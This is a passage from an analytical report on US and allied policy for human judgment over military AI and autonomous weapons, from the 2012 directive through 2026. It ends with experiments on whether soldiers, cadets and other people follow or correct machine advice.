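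The US delegation also argued that no new law was necessary. The law of war already provides a "robust and appropriate framework", according to the United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), and the United States (2019) added that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. On this view, commanders remain responsible whatever weapon they use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made a good counterargument that even if a commander is legally responsible, punishing somebody who had no real chance to understand the weapon may be unfair, and courts may refuse to do it.

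The delegation used the evidence from Patriot selectively. In 2016 Meier excluded Patriot from the discussion because the talks were about future weapons, although in automatic mode it fits the Pentagon's own definition of an autonomous weapon system and it offered some of the best evidence available about how people supervise one. In 2018 the delegation cited Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft to show that failures can often result from operator error and that better training could prevent them, but investigators had blamed the equipment as well as the training.

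### Ten seconds to approve a strike

Suppose software monitoring drone video labels a lorry near a village as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike. The operator, who has ten seconds before the lorry disappears under trees, approves the strike. A missile then guides itself to the lorry.

Under the 2012 directive, the operator's click counts as selecting the target, even if the operator hardly looked at the screen, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If the software had launched the missile by itself, three senior officials would have had to approve the weapon twice. The US delegation accepted in 2018 that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". But the directive's main standard concerns how much judgment the design allows, and the Pentagon could argue that ten seconds is enough for a trained operator.

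Whether an approval meets Article 36's elements depends more on what happened before the ten seconds began. An operator who has watched the lorry for an hour, knows that nobody is near it, and knows how often the software makes this mistake may need only ten seconds to confirm the decision. An operator who first sees the lorry when the recommendation appears knows little beyond what the software shows, and is close to the person with the button and the light. Article 36 would presumably accept the first approval and reject the second. Many real cases would fall between them, and the group did not specify how much an operator has to know.

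Tracking raises the testable question of whether the operator and the software together would have held fire if the lorry had been a school bus. Trainers could add wrong recommendations to an exercise and count how many the operators approve. In Skitka's experiment, students with a computer aid followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. If ten of every 100 recommended targets were wrong, and operators did no better than the students, they would approve six or seven wrong strikes. Trained operators might do much better, or they might do worse under fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition shows what to measure, but they did not set an acceptable error rate.

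The tracing condition would probably be harder to satisfy. The operator accepts responsibility for the strike but may not know how often the software misidentifies lorries. The developers may know this but think the decision belongs to the operator.

The same ten seconds could satisfy both standards on a warship in open sea if a missile were approaching, no airliners were nearby and the software had passed realistic tests. A minimum time for approval would therefore be a poor rule on its own. The Pentagon could have run the lorry test under its existing directive, which called for realistic trials, but it had not set a pass mark.

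### The five principles of 2020

The directive did not cover most military uses of AI. In 2018, the year of the Google dispute, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for all military uses of AI. The board was a group of outside advisers led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It published its proposals on 31 October 2019, after 15 months of work (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*).

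The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* drew on more than 100 experts, two public sessions and a classified exercise that tried to find weaknesses in the draft. The board pointed out that AI and autonomy are different things, and that Directive 3000.09 does not deal with AI as such or with AI outside weapons. It proposed that military AI should be:

- responsible, with people exercising appropriate judgment and answering for the results;
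- equitable, avoiding unintended bias that could harm people;
- traceable, so that technical experts understand how a system works and where its data came from;
- reliable, with a defined use and tests for that use;
- governable, so that a person or an automatic mechanism can shut down a system that misbehaves.

The board also made twelve recommendations, including that the Pentagon rank uses of AI by risk, improve its testing, and set benchmarks comparing a system's performance with people's.

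Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted the Pentagon's five ethical principles for using AI on 24 February 2020. The Associated Press's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) pointed out that they cover systems such as those that search aerial imagery for targets. They therefore applied to software like Maven's, which the directive had not covered.

The final wording in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* is firmer than the board's proposal in some places and weaker in others. Esper's version replaced "should" with "will" and asked for "judgment and care". But it no longer held people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, promised to "minimize" unintended bias rather than "avoid" it, and dropped the board's specific reference to systems that escalate a conflict.

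An inspector could check whether a system has a written description of its use, a record of tests and a way to switch it off, but would need a more precise standard to check whether personnel exercised "appropriate levels of judgment and care." The principle on bias covers the AI, not the people who rely on it, so none of the five principles directly addresses automation bias. The announcement set no deadlines and put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's new office for spreading AI through the armed forces, in charge of coordinating the work.

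### The 2022 implementation plan

The Pentagon added deadlines in June 2022 with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 47-page plan for applying the principles throughout a system's design, development and use. Its six parts covered governance, the trust of troops who use AI, buying and building systems, checking requirements, cooperation with others, and the workforce. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) reported that each part had goals and estimated timelines. Officials responsible for AI in different parts of the Pentagon had a year to send a new chief digital and artificial intelligence officer their best examples, their systems' failures and their ways of reducing risk.

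Somebody could check whether offices met these duties, because the reports had deadlines. The reports on failures could have been especially valuable if they had separated false alarms from misses and recorded how often operators caught each. But an office could meet its deadline without learning anything about its operators' judgment. The plan did affect the rules on weapons. According to the Department of Defense, the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with AI to be consistent with both the 2020 principles and the 2022 plan.

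The 2012 directive still imposed the most demanding duties of the decade. It specified which officials had to approve a weapon, at what stages, and which tests they had to see. An auditor inside the Pentagon could ask for the signatures, the legal review and the operators' training certificates, but the directive did not require the Pentagon to publish any of them.

### The National Security Commission on AI

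Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and defence. Schmidt chaired it and Work was vice chair. Its 2019 interim report warned that debates about ethics and human control should not "paralyze AI development", as Breaking Defense (2019) reported.

In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. It thought any commitments by Russia or China "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021). This was close to Work's earlier argument that authoritarian rivals would delegate more to machines. The commission also concluded that the United States could use autonomous weapons lawfully if designers built and tested them properly and "a human commander or operator" authorised their use.

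That condition requires less than Article 36 did. A person must authorise the weapon's use, but may do so once for a whole series of attacks. The order to the Lexington's air group would probably satisfy the condition.

The commission repeated the Third Offset's main promise about teaming. It expected AI to help commanders make "faster, better, and more relevant decisions", according to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, and it expected weapons that could outperform people in speed and in telling targets apart. If so, the human who authorises the weapon adds little by checking its targets, and is more useful for deciding whether to attack at all and where the weapon may operate. Work had called exploring such weapons a "moral imperative", a phrase used in the headline of Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore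 AI weapons*.

The NSCAI commissioners listed problems in human-machine interaction among the possible causes of unintended escalation, along with system failures and a pace of war that leaves less time to calm a crisis, according to Just Security's summary. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) included a separate chapter on "justified confidence" in AI. The Defense Science Board had pursued much the same goal in 2016.

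### Shared people and proof of influence

Several people carried experience from the Third Offset into these later bodies. Jack Shanahan, who had directed Maven, was running the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by August 2019. According to the Defense Innovation Board, he said there that he did not have "the time luxury of hours or days to make decisions", and that AI might be needed within seconds or microseconds. The center then had to coordinate the principle that people exercise appropriate judgment. In its announcement, the Pentagon called Shanahan one of the champions of the principles. His move shows continuity between Maven and the center, and he may well have brought lessons about unreliable detectors, but it does not prove that Maven's record shaped the wording of the principles.

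Schmidt led both the commission and the Defense Innovation Board, which dated from Carter's time as secretary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, reported that he told an audience at the university that the board had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His statement is better evidence of influence than the fact that he led both bodies, though he had an interest in claiming credit.

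The phrase "appropriate levels" of judgment appeared in the 2012 directive, then in the board's proposals and in the principles that Esper adopted. The board cited the directive and meant its principles to fit within existing policy. Because the directive predates the Third Offset, the phrase's later use is evidence of the directive's influence, not the strategy's.

The evidence of influence on law is most direct for the commission. Its former spokesperson said in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* that Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence authorisation act for 2021. The act became law in January 2021, before the commission's final report, so the recommendations came from its earlier work. The Batch's examples concerned testing recruits' aptitude for computing, training personnel staff and funding non-defence research, and none dealt with how an operator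 should judge a machine's advice.

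## Human-machine teaming in service and allied doctrine, 2018–2026

The Pentagon's rules required that weapons let people exercise judgment over the use of force, but they did not specify how many drones one person could supervise. Armed forces had to settle such details when they wrote doctrine and bought equipment. For each programme, they had to decide who assigns the task, who selects the target, who can stop the machine, and how many machines one person supervises. The number of machines planners hope to use has grown a great deal since 2018, which makes the first three decisions harder.

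### Britain's concept note and its later rules

In May 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence published *Human-Machine Teaming*, an early and fairly careful concept note about planning up to 2035. It drew heavily on American thinking. It retold the story of the 2005 chess tournament, quoted Paul Scharre near the front, and said that the United States, China and Russia had all declared strategies for gaining an "offset advantage" through robotics and AI. But it also cited John Hawley's study of Patriot and warned that complex automated systems tend to collapse rather than degrade gradually when they fail.

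The ministry rejected the habit of automating whatever is possible and leaving the rest to people, which Bainbridge had criticised in 1983. Its rule of thumb was that a machine suits a task if somebody can write clear rules and measures for it. Storming a building is a poor candidate because a soldier may have to judge whether a child who has picked up a gun is a combatant.

Under the concept, a person gives the machine a broad task, such as going to a map square, watching an area and reporting only enemy units. People remain responsible for judging risk and adjust the level of automation as the situation changes. Drones belong to a shared pool, and whoever understands the situation best takes control of the most suitable one. Someone in an operations room might briefly borrow a drone's camera without being allowed to fly it. The pool makes it less obvious who can stop a drone, so the ministry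 wanted each drone to have an owner who keeps track of who borrows it.

In 2016 the ministry's own laboratory and the company Qinetiq ran trials in which operators coped with up to four or five systems at once, as long as none of them needed concentrated attention. One person could watch video from four circling drones, but an operator who had to fly one drone through difficult terrain under threat would ignore the others, intentionally or not. The ministry also said, citing a 2004 paper, that one operator could control 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared on the screen as a single object. Checking what each drone has found is much more work than steering the swarm this way.

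Reliability also matters more as the number of machines grows. When automation becomes less reliable, operators with many machines quickly lose trust in the whole system, and their workload rises. The ministry wanted automatic alerts to call the operator's attention back in time, but these help only if the machine detects its own problem. The ministry also warned against filtering information until only one rational choice remains, which would create "the illusion of a human made decision". It thought standards and certification would be critical, but left them for later.

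The UK Ministry of Defence published many of those standards in November 2024 in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936. Project teams must analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI, at every level of autonomy, and show that there is no "accountability gap". If a system in service behaves outside acceptable limits, its users must withdraw it until somebody at the right level has reviewed it. Projects with the highest ethical risk need approval from one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, from ministers. These rules cover more than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 because they apply to decision-support software and some personnel software as well as weapons.

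JSP 936 also adopts "meaningful human control", the phrase that US officials had resisted. The ministry says people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a system's life. This position is closer to the American one than to Article 36's demand for control over each attack.

JSP 936's section on human-AI teams sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. Some of the provisions most relevant to automation bias are only recommendations. For example, when AI advises an operator, teams "should" identify other sources of information so that they can tell how much the AI influences decisions. The ministry admits that JSP 936 is in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the tools it depends on are still in development.

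### Ninety seconds under an ally's standard

Allies who fight together may follow different rules. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American and British wording with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike that a partner's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. Australia had published principles for military AI that March, but no operating standard for this decision. In practice, according to the article, Australian commanders follow whatever standard the partner has built into the tool.

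The article suggests drills that units could try. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each item. In another, a second officer has to agree to riskier strikes. The first drill might reveal that the model is new or its data suspect. The second drill may help less than it seems to, judging by Skitka's research on two-person crews.

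### Soldiers and ground robots

In 2023 the US Army began planning "human-machine integrated formations", units that combine soldiers with ground robots and drones. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, wanted machines rather than soldiers to make first contact with an enemy.

In an earlier Army trial at Fort Carson in 2020, two soldiers in an armoured carrier operated each robotic combat vehicle, one driving and the other handling the sensors and weapon. They assigned tasks, selected targets and could stop the robot, much like the crew of an ordinary vehicle. Working remotely kept them further from danger but did not reduce the number of soldiers needed. Ditches, trees and rubble make driving on land harder to automate than flying, and a robot that keeps getting stuck takes up its operator's attention. One soldier will be able to supervise several robots only when the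 robots can navigate on their own.

### Measuring a pilot's trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used close air combat to test trust between pilots and software. DARPA expected pilots to soon fly alongside drones and work more like team captains, according to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019). The programme became famous for the AlphaDogfight contest in August 2020, in which eight teams of contractors wrote software to fly simulated fighters. The winner then beat a human pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's advanced course for weapons instructors, five to nothing. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) attributes the result to the software's better aiming and decisions.

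The simulator gave the software the opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does, so the score exaggerates how well it would have fought in the air. The contest also did not test teaming, although Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that human-machine teams were the programme's real goal, according to Nextgov's *Critical Update* (2021).

In the trust experiments, software flew the dogfight while the pilot acted as mission commander and could take over at any time. An eye tracker on the helmet recorded where the pilot looked. A pilot who trusted the software would be expected to concentrate on the mission, while one who doubted it would keep looking back at the dogfight or take the controls. In the first phase, the company SoarTech used pilots' actions and physiological data to measure and model their trust, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech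 to Measure Human*. The next step was to compare that trust with what the software could do.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School paid for a similar experiment in real flight. Nine pilots did a mission task while software flew their aircraft in a dogfight, in nine scenarios. Three measures looked promising as signs of trust: how often pilots switched the software off, how often they checked on it, and how hard they were working. The researchers could not yet tell whether a pilot's trust was too high, too low or about right, which would matter most to a commander. For example, a pilot who never looks at the dogfight would appear to trust the software equally whether it was flying well or badly.

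The researchers checked these measures against pilots' own reports of their trust, which may be a poor standard. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 17 military aviators in a simulator and found that their stated trust in automation was not enough to predict whether they would use it. Both studies are small, but they suggest that armed forces should watch what operators do rather than rely on questionnaires.

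DARPA also moved its software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that flew against a crewed F-16 in 2023 with safety pilots on board. The year before, Javorsek had argued that the Air Force was trying to go straight to full autonomy with one test aircraft and very few flight hours, while carmakers had spent 20 years and hundreds of millions of miles with people supervising partly automated cars. He wanted the Air Force to turn whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft and count the hours between the times a pilot had to take over. That would provide far more evidence, though it would still miss any mistake the pilot failed to notice.

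### Uncrewed aircraft beside piloted fighters

Of the systems the US services are planning, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft most closely resemble the uncrewed wingmen that Robert Work described in 2015. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, a pilot in a crewed fighter gives the drone basic directions, and its software works out details such as a route around a no-fly zone.

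The software can also identify threats and recommend attacking them. According to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness*, operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the release of weapons, and test teams have made the software ask permission during flights. One speaker quoted in the article attributed this to Directive 3000.09, which he took to require human control of lethal decisions. The directive is less strict than that, so the Air Force has chosen to require the pilot's approval and could relax that requirement.

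In July 2025 the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in a training scenario in Florida, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System*. Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, had said in January 2025 that one fighter could control more drones than planners had thought, and with less sophisticated autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Exactly how many is classified. His claim is surprising because simpler software usually leaves the pilot with more to do. Perhaps the drones mostly follow fixed plans that need few decisions, but outsiders cannot check this, or how many errors the pilots caught.

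In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts for the first generation of these aircraft and created a market in which six vendors compete to supply the autonomy software, according to Air Force Materiel Command. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* calls this "software sold separately." Buying the software separately should make it easier to improve. But new software may also change how a familiar aircraft behaves from one month to the next, so the trust a pilot learned with one version may be wrong for the next.

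The pilot may not always be nearby. Air Force descriptions also include drones operating alone or in swarms without continuous supervision, according to Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026). Operators would then set objectives and limits on engagements beforehand, which differs from confirming that each target is hostile.

### What a machine needs to be a teammate

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), produced by a committee for the Air Force Research Laboratory, reviewed research on human teams and considered how much of it applies to machines. The committee defined a team as a group whose members share a goal, have different roles and depend on one another to reach it. A soldier depends on a map, but the map is not a teammate because it has no role of its own and cannot adapt to the soldier. An AI teammate needs some autonomy and must be able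 to communicate, coordinate with others, and help when another member is overloaded. The committee judged that existing AI fell "substantially short".

The committee thought people and AI would outperform either alone only if the people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. The Third Offset's first assumption, that the team is better than its members, would therefore hold only if designers made it true. The committee also thought people should generally have authority over the AI, for ethical reasons and because people perform better when they stay involved.

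According to the summary of the National Academies report, thirty years of research had shown that people struggle to monitor complex automation, and the committee expected this to continue even as AI improved. Because the AI's accuracy directly affects people's decisions, the summary says people "cannot be viewed as independent adjudicators" of its recommendations.

The committee listed 57 research objectives, with deadlines from one to 15 years away, and called them prerequisites for introducing AI safely into critical operations. Researchers still had to learn how someone on the loop regains an understanding of the situation, and when control should pass between person and machine. They also needed better measures of trust, ways to detect biases that people and AI reinforce in each other, and places to test whole teams. The armed services bought equipment before this work was finished.

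### Teammate or tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate". He argues that it implies more than designers can deliver and may leave users deceived or disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that people are in control. A human teammate can notice that an order makes no sense and be held to account afterwards. An operator who expects the same of software may check it less. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist quoted in Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren’t Fellow Travelers*, says the metaphor encourages designers to imitate human abilities when they should exploit what computers do differently.

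The National Academies committee replied that the word describes how members of a team depend on each other and does not imply that they are equal in ability, responsibility or authority. Military teams have long included dogs and other animals, and nobody expects a search dog to work like a person. The committee thought the idea useful because it makes designers plan for communication and mutual support.

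That is a good defence of the word as a guide for engineers, but it does not address what an operator hears. A handler trains with a dog for months and learns its habits, whereas a pilot may receive new software overnight. Still, changing the word would not remove the machine's influence. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports an experiment in which groups worked with either a helpful or an unhelpful AI assistant. People trusted the unhelpful one much less, but it still drew their attention to whatever it mentioned and affected the words they used, even though they regarded the assistant as an outsider. Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose the word "sidekick" instead.

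### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years to counter China's advantage in mass. In 2025 the Pentagon passed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Both efforts made it more important for one person to direct many machines, because a force that needs an operator for every drone can grow only as fast as it trains operators.

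In July 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems and defences against them (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up all the services' use of drones and robots. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston 2026).

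As of early December 2026 the command exists only as a plan, and a team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that gives the dates. The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

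The memo gives the command the mission of building and sustaining affordable uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission as reported does not cover how many machines one person should supervise. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth did announce new military specialties and career paths for people who work with autonomous systems. That could matter a great deal, because specialists can build up the practice and knowledge of a system's faults that Patriot crews lacked.

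The war in Ukraine was probably a more important cause of the command than the Third Offset, since it showed commanders what cheap drones could do. Hegseth justified the command by citing the war and recent advances in drones and AI targeting. But Work and Brimley had argued for large numbers of cheap, expendable drones in 2014, and Owen West, who leads Project Agincourt, is on leave from the innovation office that Carter set up during the Third Offset.

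### One operator and eighty drones

If one operator supervises 80 drones, the number in the British concept note, and each drone needs a decision every ten minutes on average, the operator must make a decision every seven and a half seconds on average. If reviewing the video properly takes 30 seconds per decision, the operator can keep up with only 20 drones.

The obvious solution is to approve a group of attacks at once, for instance on any radar vehicle in a certain valley during the next hour. The operator still assigns the task but chooses only a type of target, as the commander does in Work's story about the carrier Lexington. If each drone identifies one vehicle and the software is right 95 percent of the time, about four of the 80 identifications will be wrong, and the operator may never see those errors.

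Stopping the machines also becomes harder. An operator can recall one drone only after noticing a problem with it. Recalling all 80 is simpler, but it means abandoning the mission, so a busy operator will hesitate to do it over a single doubtful picture. Both orders depend on a radio link that the enemy will try to jam.

This is probably no longer a team in the National Academies' sense. The committee excluded even a group of people who each report to an officer and receive orders separately, because they do not depend on one another. The drones might qualify as a team among themselves, with the operator as their commander, if they share information and cover for each other's losses. A commander of soldiers can delegate in this way partly because soldiers understand what the commander wants and can object when an order no longer fits. In 2016, the Defense Science Board still considered machines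 with that ability a distant prospect.

The human role therefore shifts to deciding, before launch, where the swarm may go, what it may attack and whether it is reliable enough to send. The services could test how much operators can supervise after launch by planting false targets in exercises with four drones per operator, then 20, then 80.

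## Experiments on whether people correct machine advice or follow it, 2019–2026

Since 2019 researchers have run simpler versions of such a test, usually with one person judging one recommendation at a time. Their results bear on the Third Offset's assumptions that a person and a machine together outperform either alone and that the person notices the machine's errors. Soldiers and cadets in these experiments followed machine advice less readily than many critics of military AI had predicted. That is good news, but a person who distrusts a machine can still miss its mistakes.

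### A replica targeting system in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the largest of these studies with military participants. It used a copy of the screens and functions of a real targeting decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes, using information that came from human intelligence officers in some cases and from the software in others.

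In an experiment described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from officers than when it came from a machine, especially when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is as good as the alternative. Shereshevsky reported "no evidence of automation bias in this context" but added that this was a single study with clear limits.

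The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that soldiers will defer to software simply because it is software. But it compared people's trust in two sources rather than counting the errors they caught. A group that approved 80 percent of the wrong strikes that officers recommended and 70 percent of the wrong strikes that software recommended would show algorithm aversion, but would still let most of the software's errors through.

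Of these experiments, the one described in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* had the participants and equipment closest to those in war. It was still a survey, so participants knew that nobody would die. Most of them had presumably not spent months using a system that was nearly always right, and people tend to stop checking a system's advice after that kind of experience.

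### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged from the wings, wing tips and tail whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures. After answering, a cadet usually received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. In the five easier rounds, a careful person could see the right answer, so dropping a correct answer to follow wrong advice was an avoidable mistake.

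The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. These figures appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

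Both rates are far below the two thirds that Skitka's students reached in the 1990s. One likely reason is that the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. They also had nothing else to do, whereas Skitka's students were busy with a joystick. And the advice at West Point was wrong about half the time, so the cadets had little reason to rely on it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who concluded that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator whose software is right 99 times in 100 may therefore do much worse than the cadets did.

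The count of automation bias cases also leaves out cadets whose first answer was wrong and who then received wrong advice confirming it, because they did not change their minds. In combat, the result would be the same as if they had.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and concluded that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure probably overstates aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and the advice agreed with it, leaving nothing to change. The cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. The researchers accept that some people may have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the machine.

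Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The comparison group changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. The researchers took the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in the field if the description were true. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right, so the result also shows that an empty assurance could sway the cadets.

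The study used suitable participants and a realistic kind of task for modeling war, but it took a median of only 12 minutes and volunteers earned a tiny course bonus. It also tested only one kind of automation bias, and did not test whether participants would miss something when the machine gave no alert.

### About 9,000 people in nine countries

The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022, they gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice.

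Horowitz and Kahn mainly asked how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance that people would change their answer was 20 percent for those at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those at the top. They compared this pattern with the way beginners in many subjects become overconfident once they have learned a little.

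The curve is plausible, but it shows how often people followed advice, not how often they were wrong to, because switching to a correct answer also counted. The participants also had good reason to accept help, since in the practice rounds they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, and guessing would have produced 2.5. The experiment is therefore useful for understanding general attitudes to machine advice, but much less so for trained operators, who can usually do the job without the machine.

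### Labels on a gunner's screen in Australia

Project Maven's detectors labelled objects and left the decision to people. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested how such labels affect decisions to shoot. In August and September 2024, they asked trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party. Participants watched filmed scenes in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, and clicked a mouse to fire. Some clips had a correct label, some a wrong one and some none.

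In the first round, 54 trainees made the right decision 77.6 percent of the time, and the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect. Trainees remained very confident even when they were wrong.

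Wrong labels did not mislead people, but correct labels did not help them either, even on clips they often misjudged. One set of clips included an oddly shaped camera. In the clear version, the researchers estimated with a model that trainees had a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly about a uniformed person with a rifle, but only a 32 percent chance if the person had the camera. An accurate label should have prevented many of those shootings.

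The samples are too small to show that labels never matter. In the blurred clips, the model's estimates for one scene differed by 18 percentage points between a wrong label and no label, but the difference was not statistically significant. Watching one figure in a short video resembles what a soldier does with a remote weapon sight. The task is a poorer guide to how an analyst searches hours of footage and depends on the labels to decide where to look.

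### When a person and a machine beat either alone

There is far more evidence on whether people and AI together outperform either alone, though most of it comes from civilian work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

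The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that cared only about the measured score would, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

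The average hides a large split:

| Situation | Combination compared with the better one alone |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | 0.46 better |
| The AI was better than people | 0.54 worse |
| Choosing between fixed options | 0.27 worse |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | 0.19 better, but not statistically significant |

One research team tested people and an AI on two tasks set up in the same way. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI alone 73 percent, but the two together only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the machine when it is right.

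This complicates the Third Offset's case, because a human reviewer adds most when already better than the machine, whereas planners often want a machine because it is faster or more accurate than their people. Approving or rejecting a target is also a choice between fixed options, the kind of task in which human-machine combinations did worse. However, results varied widely between experiments, and the loss may have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

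Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some entries are probably wrong. But the two analyses reached similar results with almost no studies in common.

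There are exceptions, such as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, outperformed GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o raised people's scores by an average of 24 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 16. The skill that mattered seems to have been getting useful answers from the model and checking them for errors. Both models were far behind the best available by late 2026, and people may have less to add as models improve.

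The pooled studies measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and quality. They did not cover accountability for deaths or any legal or moral requirement that a person decide, which remain separate arguments for human review even where it makes the measured results slightly worse.

### How the Army and the Navy organised their crews

Experiments with individuals miss the effect of orders and routine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, compared how the US Army used Patriot with how the US Navy used Aegis. The two systems offer much the same choices. Crews can identify radar tracks by hand or let the computer do it, and they can approve each launch or let the system fire while they watch.

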